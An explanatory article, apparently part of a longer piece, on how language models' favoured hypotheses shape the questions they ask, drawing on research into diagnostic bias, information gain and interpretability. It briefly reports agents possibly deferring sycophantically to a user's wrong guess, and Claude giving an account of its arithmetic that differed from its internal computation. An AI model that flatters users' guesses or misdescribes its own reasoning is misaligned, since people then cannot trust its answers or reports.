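# How a language model's working hypotheses steer the questions it asks

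## What a working hypothesis is and how it can guide a question

Language models increasingly work as agents that interview patients, trace software faults and search document collections, choosing at each step what to ask or open next. A working hypothesis is the answer or explanation that such a model currently favours while it is still gathering information. Whether or not the model writes it down, the hypothesis can affect which question the model asks next, and therefore which facts it obtains.

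*MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of simulated consultations for testing language models, describes two examiners who are given the same opening complaint, a headache that has lasted about three weeks. The true cause is giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can permanently blind a patient in both eyes if untreated. One examiner asks about scalp tenderness, jaw pain when chewing and changes in vision; the patient confirms these symptoms, and the examiner reaches the right diagnosis. The other asks only about stress, screen time, hydration and family history, and doesn't say which diagnosis it favours until it finally diagnoses a tension-type headache.

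The two dialogues are an illustration, and the researchers ran no models as examiners, so the case provides no measurements. It does show that the problem lies in which questions the second examiner chose, because hardly any answer to them could have pointed to the arteries. Each question is reasonable on its own, and the patient may have answered all of them truthfully.

### The loop of an interactive agent

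An interactive agent works in a loop. It reads the record so far, which at the start may be one sentence from a patient or a single error message, and favours the one or few explanations that seem most plausible. It then chooses a question. The answer makes those explanations more or less plausible, and the agent either asks again or commits to a conclusion. In MTDiag, the examiner starts with only the chief complaint, and a second model plays the patient by picking replies from a fixed pool. The conversation ends when the examiner gives a diagnosis or runs out of turns.

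Doctors follow much the same cycle. The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes how they gather information, interpret it and form a working diagnosis, while continually checking whether they have enough information. The working diagnosis may be a single disease or a list that they narrow as they get answers.

*InfoGatherer* (2026), which presents a system for choosing questions, formalizes the loop. There is a finite set of hypotheses, one of which is true. At step $t$ the agent has a belief state $b_t$, which is its confidence in each hypothesis. It asks a question $q_t$, receives an answer $a_t$, computes a new belief state $b_{t+1}$, and repeats until its confidence in one hypothesis is high enough. Anyone can read this system's working hypothesis from $b_t$. An ordinary language model agent has no explicit belief state, only the text of the conversation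 and the internal activity that text produces, so its working hypothesis can go unseen.

"Question" here covers any act of inquiry, including a search query, a test or the opening of a file. Searching adds a step that an interview mostly lacks, because the agent has to decide what to look for and then which results to read. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) studied agents with two tools. One returned the titles and snippets of up to three documents, and the other opened a single document in full. In the experiments on initial guesses, the agents were limited to eight calls across both tools.

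A favoured explanation can influence which question the agent picks, how it interprets the answer and whether it stops asking. This influence is not a fault in itself. An agent could ask a person with a headache any number of questions, and it needs some idea of the likely causes to pick out the relevant ones. How good a guided question is depends on how much its answer can be expected to reduce the agent's uncertainty. This expected reduction is called expected information gain.

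### What a model computes but does not write

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It does a large amount of internal computation before each token, but the text shows only the resulting token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced some of this computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. Given a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The word "Texas" did not appear in the text, but the researchers found internal activity that represented Texas and led to the answer.

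The same team found that before the model began the second line of a rhyming couplet, it had already activated candidates for the line's last word, including "rabbit", and it then wrote a line that led to one of them. So an unwritten target can shape the words before it, much as an unwritten diagnosis might shape the questions a model asks. These results show only what can happen in one model, released in 2024. The researchers found planned words in about half the poems they examined, and their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

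Internal activity can even contradict the output. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a small model that answered "yes" on all 1,200 trials of a task where half the right answers were "no", so it scored exactly 50%. A probe, a small classifier trained to read information from a model's internal activity, got 89.8% of the same trials right. Someone who saw only the model's answers would have concluded that it could not tell the cases apart.

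### Three things called a hypothesis

Researchers apply the word "hypothesis" to three different objects, and they collect evidence about each in a different way.

A stated hypothesis is the guess a model writes down when asked. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven models a rule-discovery game in which the model states its current guess at a hidden rule about number triples, then proposes a triple to test. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) uses a version of Twenty Questions in which the model must give its best guess after every turn, outside the dialogue. Stated guesses are easy to collect, and the turn each one came from is known, so a researcher can compare each guess with the question that followed.

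A model's stated guess is imperfect evidence of the guess that actually guides its questions. When Claude added 36 and 59 and a user asked how, it described carrying the one. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the internal computation instead ran along parallel paths, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. That example concerns arithmetic, however, and when Jhaveri and colleagues checked their own game, they found that the announced rule generally reflected the model's current hypothesis. Asking for a guess may also create some of the commitment it was meant to measure, because once "probably migraine" is in the conversation, the model reads it again at every later turn.

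A planted hypothesis is a guess that experimenters put into the prompt. Xiao and Yu asked their agents who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables, a work that exists only in fictional documents they had generated. In one version, the user suggests a wrong answer, "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure", and asks the agent to check it. Another version suggests the right answer, Dagny Vantiel. A further version names nobody but tells the agent to state an initial hypothesis before searching, so the guess is stated rather than planted. Experimenters know exactly what a planted guess is and can remove it, but they cannot know whether the model came to favour it. An agent that searches for Maren Corvane may only be doing what the user seemed to want. Xiao and Yu accept that their results with users' guesses fit trust in the user, or sycophancy, just as well as confirmation bias.

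A hidden hypothesis affects what the model does but never appears in its output. The second examiner's leaning towards migraine or tension headache is hidden in this way, so researchers have to infer it. They can do this from the model's behaviour. Chouayfati and colleagues propose extracting the symptoms an examiner asks about, looking up which diseases they belong to, and flagging the examiner if all the symptoms belong to one wrong candidate. This inference can be wrong because diseases share symptoms, and because a model that favoured no diagnosis could produce the same transcript by reciting a stock list of headache questions. Researchers can also examine the model's internal activity, for instance with a probe. This can detect a guess that the model's questions have not yet revealed, but detecting the guess doesn't show that the model uses it.

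### Four ways for an inquiry to fail

An agent that reaches the wrong answer may have made its mistake at any of several points in the loop. Some invented variations on the headache case and the search for an author show how these mistakes differ.

| Failure | With the headache patient | In a document search |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the wrong thing | Asks about screen time when a question about vision would separate the candidates | Sends queries that bring up only documents about the favoured name |
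| Stopping too early | Diagnoses after one exchange, with turns to spare | Answers after the first page of results, with calls left in the budget |
| Not opening evidence that was found | Receives a blood test report and leaves the file closed | Sees a contrary document in the results and passes over it |
| Misreading evidence that was opened | Learns that chewing hurts and puts it down to clenching from stress | Reads the contrary document and gives the favoured name anyway |

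Xiao and Yu could not distinguish these failures from the final answer alone, so they logged each stage: whether a document contradicting the wrong guess appeared in the results, whether the agent opened it, and what the agent answered afterwards. With some models, the wrong guess mainly kept such documents out of the results. Other models found and opened them about as often as before but still lost accuracy. The first two stages are not fully separate, because a title and snippet can reveal part of a document's content before the agent opens it.

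In practice, too, asking poor questions and stopping early are different problems. *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026), which tested models in simulated conversations about stroke, found that some asked few questions and scored low on history-taking, while others asked several and still did not score high. A longer interview would not obviously have helped the second group. Judging whether a model stopped too early also requires a standard, but Chouayfati and colleagues note that no clinical threshold exists for how much an examiner should elicit before committing. They let the user set it.

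Asking questions that are too narrow is easily confused with stopping too early. *Evaluating Scaffolding-Oriented Multi-Agent Large Language Model System for Clinical Interview Training* (2026) describes a tutoring system for medical students that steps in when a student opens by asking whether the pain spreads to the right shoulder and gets worse after fatty food. The system labels this "premature closure", but the student has only just begun the interview and has not reached a conclusion. The problem is that the questions are too narrow for that point in the interview, and fixing that requires a different remedy from the one for stopping too early.

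An agent can also fail for reasons unrelated to any hypothesis. It can leave a document unopened because its budget ran out, or misread one because it doesn't know enough to see what the document implies.

### Anchoring, premature closure and confirmation bias

The usual names for these errors come from psychology and medicine, and papers define them inconsistently. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* defines confirmation bias as both seeking evidence for a diagnosis already made and ignoring evidence against it, which covers failures at both ends of the loop. *Rethinking clinical decision-making to improve clinical reasoning* uses the term only for ignoring contrary evidence, while Jhaveri and colleagues use it for seeking supporting evidence. Chouayfati and colleagues use "anchoring bias" for a line of questioning that serves only to confirm an initial hypothesis, so the second examiner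 would count as anchored in one paper and confirmation-biased in another, based on the same four topics.

Confirmation bias in inquiry means choosing tests that favour the current hypothesis when other available tests would be more informative. Of the four failures, it covers asking the wrong thing and, in a search, leaving contrary results unopened, since both are choices about what information to obtain. It does not cover misreading. A positive test, meaning a question that the favoured hypothesis predicts will get a "yes", is biased only if another available test would be more informative.

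Premature closure means committing to a conclusion before gathering enough information, so it is a form of stopping too early. *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005) reviewed 100 cases of error and found premature closure to be the most common cause, though it defined the term slightly differently, as failing to keep considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) broaden the definition further to include any inappropriate commitment under uncertainty. Some of their tests are exam questions with the correct option removed. A model that picks one of the remaining options has made a wrong commitment, but it hasn't stopped too early, because it had no inquiry to stop.

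Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first information or the first guess. It can lead to any of the four failures, but it is easiest to see when an agent reads contrary evidence and barely changes its guess. *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors* describes how a doctor who fixates early may stop adjusting too soon, or may spend the time selectively collecting support for the first impression.

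These are hard to tell apart from the outside, even in people. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 58 medical students written cases, some with a misleading detail near the start. The students read the cases with that detail faster (0.436 seconds per word, compared with 0.490) and diagnosed them less accurately. The researchers interpret the faster reading as a direct sign of premature closure, which they regard as a consequence of confidence in an early wrong diagnosis rather than a bias in its own right. They acknowledge that confirmation bias could produce the same pattern. The result is also harder to apply to interviews because the students could not ask for more information, so the experiment could not measure when they would have stopped asking.

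### Correlation and causation

The weaker of two kinds of evidence that a hypothesis guides a model's questions is correlation, meaning that the questions match a guess. Jhaveri and colleagues measure the match by having a language model turn each announced rule into a short program, then running the proposed triple through it to see whether the triple fits the rule. Even when the match is close, something earlier may have produced both the guess and the question. The word "headache" could lead a model to guess migraine and, separately, to ask about screen time because that is a usual thing to ask about. The guess would then have no effect on the question.

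Causation requires that changing the guess changes the questions. Xiao and Yu run the same agent twice in each fictional world, with the same question, documents, tools and budget, and vary only the sentence that contains the guess. If $Z_w$ is 1 when the agent in world $w$ opens a contrary document and 0 when it does not, the effect over $n$ worlds is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{w}\left[Z_w(\text{no guess}) - Z_w(\text{wrong guess})\right]$$

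A positive value means that the wrong guess made the agent less likely to open evidence against that guess. Such a value is good evidence that the added sentence changed the search, but it doesn't show whether the sentence did so by becoming the model's own working hypothesis.

To test whether a hidden hypothesis guides a question, researchers have to change the hypothesis inside the model. Lindsey and colleagues made this kind of change with the Dallas prompt. When they suppressed the activity that represented Texas and switched on the activity for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. Such a swap can also have no effect. In the arithmetic problems of *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), a probe could read an intermediate value 64% of the time before the model had written any of its reasoning. The researchers then replaced the model's internal state at the positions they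 had read, from the twelfth layer onwards, but the value the model went on to write never changed in 40 pairs of problems. Similarly, if a probe read "migraine" from the second examiner's internal activity, that would not show that the diagnosis guided the next question unless swapping the diagnosis changed the question from one about screen time to one about the scalp.

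## When a question guided by a hypothesis is a good question

Even if swapping the diagnosis changed the examiner's next question, that question might still be a good one. Psychologists have argued since the early 1960s about when questions guided by a hypothesis are worth asking, and much of the argument concerns a number puzzle.

### The 2-4-6 puzzle

The psychologist Peter Wason published the puzzle in 1960. An experimenter thinks of a rule that some sets of three numbers fit, and tells the player that 2, 4, 6 fits it. The player proposes other sets, and the experimenter truthfully answers yes or no to each. The player announces the rule when confident of having found it.

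Most people soon think of a rule like "increasing by 2". They can try a triple that fits this guess, such as 6, 8, 10 (a positive test), or one that doesn't, such as 2, 4, 7 (a negative test). Wason's players relied mainly on positive tests and often grew confident of a wrong rule. The real rule was "increasing numbers", so a player who proposes only triples that increase by 2 will always hear "yes". The triple 2, 4, 7 also gets a "yes", which shows that the guess is wrong.

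Wason designed the puzzle to show the danger of seeking confirmation, and he concluded that people do seek it. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, agreed that people rely on positive tests but disputed that this is generally a mistake. Whether relying on them is a mistake depends on how the hypothesis relates to the true rule, which the player doesn't know.

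### Which tests can refute which hypotheses

Let $H$ be the set of cases that the hypothesis says will fit, and $R$ the set that really do. A case refutes the hypothesis if it is in one set but not the other. Only a positive test can find a case in $H$ but outside $R$, and only a negative test can find one in $R$ but outside $H$. The other two outcomes, a "yes" to a positive test and a "no" to a negative one, are consistent with the hypothesis but don't prove it, since they can also occur when the hypothesis is wrong.

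$H$ and $R$ can be related in five ways. In the table, the player's hypothesis is always "increasing by 2", and most of the examples are from Klayman and Ha.

| The hypothesis is | If the true rule is | Can a positive test refute it? | Can a negative test refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | Increasing numbers | Never | Yes: 2, 4, 7 fits the rule |
| Too broad | Consecutive even numbers | Yes: 1, 3, 5 doesn't fit the rule | Never |
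| Partly overlapping | Three even numbers | Yes: 1, 3, 5 doesn't fit the rule | Yes: 4, 6, 2 fits the rule |
| Disjoint from the rule | Impossible here, because 2, 4, 6 fits both | Yes, every time | Yes, if the case happens to fit the rule |
| Identical to the rule | Increasing by 2 | Never | Never |

The first row is Wason's puzzle. In the second row, the usual advice to try to break your own rule would fail just as badly. A player who tested only triples that do not go up by 2 would hear "no" every time, as the hypothesis predicts, and would never find out that 1, 3, 5 is also a "no". In the last row, the hypothesis is correct, so no test can refute it, but the player can't prove it is correct without checking every possible case.

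Klayman and Ha concluded that people had been using "seeking disconfirmation" to mean both testing cases that the hypothesis says will not fit and testing the cases most likely to prove the hypothesis wrong. These are the same in Wason's puzzle but not in general. Suppose a manufacturer believes that television commercials are the way to advertise its products. If any visual medium works, it will learn this only by trying something other than television. But if only prime-time television works, it will learn this only by running more television commercials and seeing some fail.

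Experimenters can build a task so that one row of the table applies. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaced the numbers with words and drew the opening examples from a narrower category than the hidden one. In one game the rule is "animals", but the opening examples are a pocketed bat, a skimmer and a tarsius glis, which are all vertebrates. A player that guesses "vertebrates" and proposes more vertebrates will never be contradicted. The benchmark reports the share of positive tests as "Confirmation bias". That name is reasonable when a hypothesis is too narrow but would be misleading when it is too broad, so the researchers also had a model label how each hypothesis related to the true rule.

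### Why positive tests suit rare things

An agent usually can't tell which row it is in, but it may know roughly how common the thing it is looking for is. Klayman and Ha showed that this is often enough to choose between the two kinds of test. Write $s_R$ for the share of all cases that fit the true rule and $s_H$ for the share that the hypothesis picks out. Let $z^+$ be the chance that a positive test refutes the hypothesis and $z^-$ the chance that a negative test does. Then

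$$z^+ = 1 - \frac{s_R}{s_H} + z^-\,\frac{1-s_H}{s_H}$$

If the hypothesis is about the right size, so that both shares equal some $s$, the first two terms cancel and

$$z^+ = z^-\,\frac{1-s}{s}$$

When the target is a minority of cases, a positive test is more likely than a negative one to expose an error. Suppose 100 people in a population of 10,000 have a disease, and a theory picks out 100 people but is right about only 50 of them. Examining someone the theory picks out reveals a mistake half the time, while examining one of the other 9,900 reveals a mistake about once in 200 tries, because only 50 of them have the disease.

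A rare target isn't enough to make a positive test useful, as Wason's own rule shows. "Increasing numbers" covers only about a sixth of triples drawn from a large range, so the target is rare. But the hypothesis "increasing by 2" covers a far smaller share, and every triple that fits it also fits the rule, so a positive test can't refute it. An agent that suspects its hypothesis is too specific therefore has a reason to test cases outside it, even when the target is rare.

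The seriousness of a mistake can also matter more than the chance of finding it. An employer that mainly fears hiring incompetent people should check on the people it judged competent, which is a positive test. With a serious communicable disease, missing a case is the worse mistake, so Klayman and Ha recommend examining people who tested negative, even though most of them will not have the disease.

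All of this assumes that one contrary answer is enough to reject a hypothesis, which is rarely true in medicine. A patient with a tension headache may also have a sore jaw for an unrelated reason. Klayman and Ha extended the analysis to such cases and reached nearly the same advice, which is to choose the kind of test whose chance of contradicting the hypothesis is furthest above the error rate that even the best hypothesis would have. But this advice is for choosing between kinds of test, and an agent conducting an interview has to choose between individual questions.

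### Expected information gain

The usual measure for this is expected information gain, which is built from entropy. Entropy is a measure of how unpredictable an answer is. If the possible answers $y$ have probabilities $p(y)$, then

$$\mathrm{Ent}[p(y)] = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

A yes-or-no answer that could equally well go either way has an entropy of 1 bit. One that will be "yes" nine times out of ten has 0.47 bits, and a certain answer has none. For a question $q$ and hypotheses $\theta$, the expected information gain is

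$$\mathrm{EIG}(q) = \mathrm{Ent}[p(y\mid q)] - \sum_\theta p(\theta)\,\mathrm{Ent}[p(y\mid \theta, q)]$$

The first term is the agent's current uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty about the answer that would remain, on average, if the agent knew which hypothesis was true. The difference is the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the hypothesis, and it equals how much the answer will reduce the agent's uncertainty about the hypotheses, on average.

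In an invented example, an agent assigns a probability of 0.8 to diagnosis A and 0.2 to diagnosis B. It can ask one of three questions.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of "yes" if A is true | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Chance of "yes" if B is true | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Overall chance of "yes" | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Entropy of the answer (bits) | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
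| Average entropy once the diagnosis is known (bits) | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Expected information gain (bits) | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Probability of A after "yes" | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| Probability of A after "no" | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.90 |

The agent starts with 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the diagnosis. Question 2 is aimed at the favourite, A, which predicts a "yes". Question 3 is aimed at the rival, B, as the question about jaw pain was aimed at giant cell arteritis. The two questions are equally informative to two decimal places. The agent isn't just looking for confirmation when it asks question 2, because a "no" is quite possible and would make B the more likely diagnosis.

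Question 1 is also aimed at the favourite, but it is worthless because A and B both predict a "yes". Asking it wastes a turn, and counting the "yes" as support for A does more harm. Suppose the agent asks three such questions and treats each "yes" as if it had come from question 2. It triples the odds on A each time, from 4:1 to 108:1 in total, and ends up 99% sure of A when it should still be 80% sure.

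Human interviewers have made this mistake. In experiments that Klayman and Ha review, people who had to find out whether someone was an extrovert often chose to ask what that person would do to liven up a party. Introverts and extroverts answer this in much the same way, so it is like question 1. Klayman and Ha thought the mistake was treating an uninformative question as informative, and saw no problem in itself with testing what the hypothesis predicts. In other experiments, people who were given better questions to choose from picked ones like "Are you shy?" for a suspected introvert. The expected answer is still "yes" if the guess is right, but it distinguishes introverts from extroverts, as with question 2.

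A hard-to-predict answer can still tell the player little. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Twenty Questions, with illustrative figures. The player is looking for a man born in the 20th century, and the candidates include Barack Obama, Steve Irwin and Elvis Presley. The answer to "Is this person European?" has an entropy of 0.97 bits, which would fall to 0.17 if the player knew who the man was, so the expected information gain is 0.80 bits. The answer to "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" has an entropy of 0.89 bits, which would fall only to 0.88, because hardly anyone knows which of the two Obama, for example, prefers. The expected gain from that question is about 0.01 bits.

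Expected information gain covers only the hypotheses the agent has thought of, and the 2-4-6 puzzle shows why this is a weakness. A player might consider only "increasing by 2" and "consecutive even numbers" and think them equally likely. The triple 1, 3, 5 then has an expected gain of one bit, because only the first hypothesis predicts a "yes", while 2, 4, 7 has none, because both predict a "no". The player will therefore propose 1, 3, 5, hear "yes", and be certain of "increasing by 2", which is wrong. Similarly, an examiner choosing between migraine and tension headache could calculate every gain correctly and still see little reason to ask about the jaw.

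### Choosing questions from an explicit list

Several research groups have built systems that make a language model's hypotheses explicit and choose questions by their expected information gain. In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) have the model list candidate answers that fit everything known so far and, separately, write several candidate questions. The system works out what reply each question would get if a given candidate answer were correct, asks the question with the highest expected gain, adds the reply to what is known and repeats the process. It treats all the candidate answers as equally likely and assumes that each implies one definite reply to each question. Under those assumptions, the best yes-or-no question splits the list of answers in half.

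They tried this on a version of Twenty Questions with 15 animals and ten questions per game. At each turn the system listed 20 animals and chose among five questions. Scores range from 0 to 10, depending on how high the right animal ranks among ten guesses, with 0 if it isn't among them. The table gives the average scores after the tenth question.

| How the question was chosen | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3 70B |
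|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes one question | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| The model writes five and picks one itself | 5.1 | 6.6 | 5.1 |
| Highest gain of five, all animals equally likely | 6.2 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| Highest gain of five, animals weighted by the model's own probabilities | 4.1 | 6.0 | 3.9 |

The second experiment used programming tasks with incomplete descriptions. Each question was a test case, and the system could run each candidate program on it to see the output. After four yes-or-no questions about tasks from HumanEval, a set of simple programming problems, 85.6% of GPT-3.5-turbo's programs were correct when the system chose the questions, compared with 70.8% when the model wrote them directly. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 81.5% and 79.6%.

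Kobalczyk and colleagues say that the gap is smaller for more capable models, but they found the opposite on harder problems. On APPS, a set of competition-level tasks, choosing questions by gain added 8.9 percentage points for GPT-3.5-turbo and 12.4 for GPT-4o-mini, the more capable model. A stronger model may need less help with easy problems but still ask poor questions about hard ones.

BED-LLM, which Choudhury and colleagues built, works similarly but allows for uncertain replies, so it can rate the question about thrash metal as a bad one. It also checks every candidate against all the earlier answers and discards those that conflict. Choudhury and colleagues added this check because even GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, regularly suggested candidates that earlier answers had already ruled out, and became too confident too early. Both problems got worse as the conversation grew longer.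 Across their Twenty Questions tests, BED-LLM raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over direct prompting and never lowered it.

These systems need many extra model calls for every question. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, 2026) moves the calculation into training. The researchers had a small model, Gemma-4-E4B, reason and then ask a question at 1,200 points in partly played games. A larger model, GPT-5, estimated the answer to each question for each of 200 animals. These estimates gave the question's expected information gain, which determined the small model's reward. After training, the model reasons and asks without the extra calls. A game took 39 seconds, compared with 2,376 seconds for BED-LLM.

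The trained model identified 43.3% of animals it had not been asked to guess in training, and 40.7% of plants, even though it had trained only on animals. It did better than the untrained model in all four categories tested. Telling the untrained model to reason before asking made it worse in all four, so the benefit came from training the reasoning. A version trained on medical guessing games also did better on MediQ, a benchmark of simulated clinical questioning. When a separate model made the diagnosis from the answers to five questions, accuracy rose from 90.5% to 94.7% on 95 skin cases and from 84.8% to 90.2% on 92 cases from specialties not covered in training. These gains are encouraging, but they represent only four and five more correct diagnoses, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

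In another experiment, Kriz and colleagues deliberately trained a model with too narrow a list of hypotheses, 100 mammals, and then had it play games about animals in general. "Is it a mammal?" is an excellent question about animals, but it earns almost no reward in training when every animal on the list is a mammal. The model solved 16.7% of the games, compared with 41.3% for one trained with 100 varied animals. It did worse than the untrained model on animals that aren't mammals, and worse than the model trained with the varied list even on mammals. Training with the narrow list gave the model the same weakness seen in the 2-4-6 puzzle.

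A question can also be the right one to ask even if it brings no immediate gain. The same researchers built an artificial task with 32 diseases and 24 tests, of which only eight are informative in any one game. One further test reveals which eight are informative but gives no information about the disease. A model rewarded only for immediate gain avoided that test and could identify 30.2% of the diseases after five tests. A model rewarded for the next two steps learned to use it first and reached 75.0%. Each figure comes from a single training run, and looking ahead helped much less in ordinary Twenty Questions. Even so, the result is a reason not to call a question poor just because its answer brought no immediate gain.

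### What the improvement suggests about unaided questions

When a system that lists hypotheses gets better results than a model that writes its question directly, the model's own questions evidently missed information they could have collected. In the first two systems, the same model supplied both the candidate answers and the candidate questions, so it already had much of the knowledge it needed to ask a better question. Kobalczyk and colleagues suspect that models are worse at writing questions that distinguish between possible answers than at producing those answers, perhaps because clarifying questions are rare in their training text.

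These comparisons don't show that a working hypothesis was steering the unaided questions, because none of them recorded which answer the model favoured when it wrote a question, or whether the question was a positive test of that answer. A model with no favoured answer could write a poor question because it misjudged how the question would divide the possibilities.

The systems also differ from direct prompting in more than one way. In the programming experiment, the direct method used the only question the model wrote, while the system chose from five. The animal experiment included a fairer comparison, in which the model wrote five questions and picked one itself. For GPT-4o-mini, this closed most of the gap (6.6 compared with 6.8). BED-LLM's check against earlier answers also corrects how the model uses the conversation, as well as which questions it chooses. Kriz and colleagues found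 that with the small Gemma model, BED-LLM was only slightly better than the model reasoning unaided, and in some categories it was worse than the model asking without any reasoning.

The last row of the animal table comes closest to showing that a model's favourites do harm. The two methods that choose questions by gain differ only in that one treats all the listed animals as equally likely and the other weights them by the model's own probabilities. The weighting lowered the score for all three models, and for two of them it did worse than letting the model write a single question. So the questions that best separate the model's favourites can be poor questions about the real answer. But the 15 animals included the pangolin, the emperor scorpion and the platypus, which a model may not guess first. The same weighting might have helped if the answers had been mostly dogs and cats.

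### Can positive testing be the sensible choice?

Klayman and Ha defended positive tests on the grounds that the things people look for are often rare. In *Wild Guesses and Mild Guesses in Active Concept Learning*, Chari and Pattanaik (2026) give a newer argument based on the guesser's limits. They propose that the question with the highest expected gain can be a bad choice for an agent that then struggles to think of new hypotheses.

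Chari and Pattanaik built a learner that has to discover a rule about the numbers from 0 to 100, such as "multiples of 4", by asking whether particular numbers fit. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, writes candidate rules as short programs. The learner gives more weight to simple programs and to those that cover fewer numbers, and drops any program that an answer contradicts. When too few are left, it asks the language model for more that fit all the answers so far. They compared three ways of choosing the next number: the one with the highest expected gain, a random one that fits the program with the most weight (a positive test), and one picked completely at random. The table gives the number of questions each method needed, up to a limit of 50.

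| True rule | Random | Positive tests | Highest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square numbers | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Multiples of 4 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Odd numbers | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Powers of 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Even numbers below 30 | 17 | 31 | 17 |
| Multiples of 3 or 7 | 13 | Not found | 8 |
| Odd multiples of 3 | 21 | 35 | 14 |
| Numbers ending in 6 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Digits that sum to less than 8 | Not found | Not found | 43 |
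| Remainder of 5 when divided by 9 | 41 | Not found | 31 |
| One less than a prime | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Twice a square, minus 2 | Not found | Not found | Not found |

On the four easy rules at the top, positive tests were faster than the questions with the highest gain. Chari and Pattanaik's explanation is that a high-gain question tends to be about a borderline number, and its answer eliminates many programs at once. The language model must then write new programs that fit an awkward set of answers. It often writes ones that are invalid or far too specific, and the learner loses time recovering. Positive tests produce answers for which the model can write sensible programs. If people also find it hard to think of new hypotheses, they argue, then what looks like confirmation bias may be a sensible way to keep the problem manageable.

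Random questions are a good test of this explanation, because a random number doesn't protect the learner from awkward answers as a positive test is supposed to. Positive tests did not beat random questions on any of the 12 rules, including the four easy ones, and were slower or failed outright on six. The easy rules therefore show that choosing by gain can backfire for this learner, but not that positive testing has any special merit.

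The tests are also not demanding. In a published trace for "powers of 2", the learner ranked the right rule first before asking any questions, so it had little left to discover. The paper gives a single count for each rule and method. It doesn't report how much the counts would vary if the learner ran again, or how often the language model wrote invalid programs after each kind of question. The counts are also hard to interpret, because the learner was supposed to stop once it was at least 95% confident in one rule, but in the trace for "multiples of 4", the high-gain learner was fully confident of "powers of 2" after two questions and continued.

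That trace also suggests a different explanation for the result. The high-gain learner began with 64 and 32, which fit both "multiples of 4" and "powers of 2", and so it came to favour the wrong rule. The learner that used positive tests started by favouring "powers of 2" and asked about 1, which is a power of 2 but not a multiple of 4. The answer was "no", which eliminated the wrong rule after one question. This is only one game, but the positive test worked there because it was informative rather than safe. In Klayman and Ha's terms, the hypothesis partly overlapped the true rule, and a positive test refuted it.

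The clearest failure of positive testing also fits the older analysis. Chari and Pattanaik report that when the true rule was "multiples of 3 or 7", the learner tended to settle on a stricter rule. If that stricter rule is "multiples of 3", every number that fits it also fits the true rule, so every positive test gets a "yes", as in Wason's puzzle. The learner found the true rule after 13 tries with random questions and after eight with high-gain questions.

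There is better support for the more general point that a question is only as useful as the hypotheses the agent can produce afterwards. None of the three methods found "one less than a prime" or "twice a square, minus 2", and BED-LLM's poor results with a small model may have a similar cause. Chari and Pattanaik suggest that an agent could begin with positive tests and switch to high-gain questions when it stops making progress or meets a contradiction. They didn't test this, and by their figures, an agent that began with random questions would have done at least as well on the easy rules.

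## Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can look at a model's internal activity to find out which answer it favours when it writes a question unaided. The clearest example is a medical prompt that Lindsey and colleagues gave to Claude 3.5 Haiku, in the same study that traced the model's reasoning from Dallas to Austin.

### Features and attribution graphs

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which computes long lists of numbers called activations. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because most take part in many unrelated tasks. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a replacement network to imitate the neurons' work using a much larger set of 30 million units, called features. Only a few features are active at a time. A feature often corresponds to something a person can name, and the researchers name it by looking at the text that activates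 it. For example, one feature is most active on the word "preeclampsia".

An attribution graph is a diagram of how features affected one another as the model produced one output from one prompt. Each node is a feature, and each link is the effect of one feature on another. The full graphs are very large, so the researchers remove whatever contributes little to the output and group features with similar meanings by hand.

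The replacement network only approximates the real model. The graph represents the differences between them as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. The network also copies the real model's attention patterns, which move information between words, without explaining them. An attribution graph is therefore a hypothesis about the real model. To test it, the researchers suppress or activate features in the real model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. They settled on their labels and groups before measuring the results.

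### The pregnant patient

The prompt describes a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant. She has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98, and her liver enzymes are mildly raised. The prompt includes the words "we can only ask about one other symptom", and the model has to complete the sentence by naming the symptom.

The model's two most likely answers were "visual disturbances" and "proteinuria" (protein in the urine). Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. The prompt doesn't mention preeclampsia, and the model named it only when it later explained its choice.

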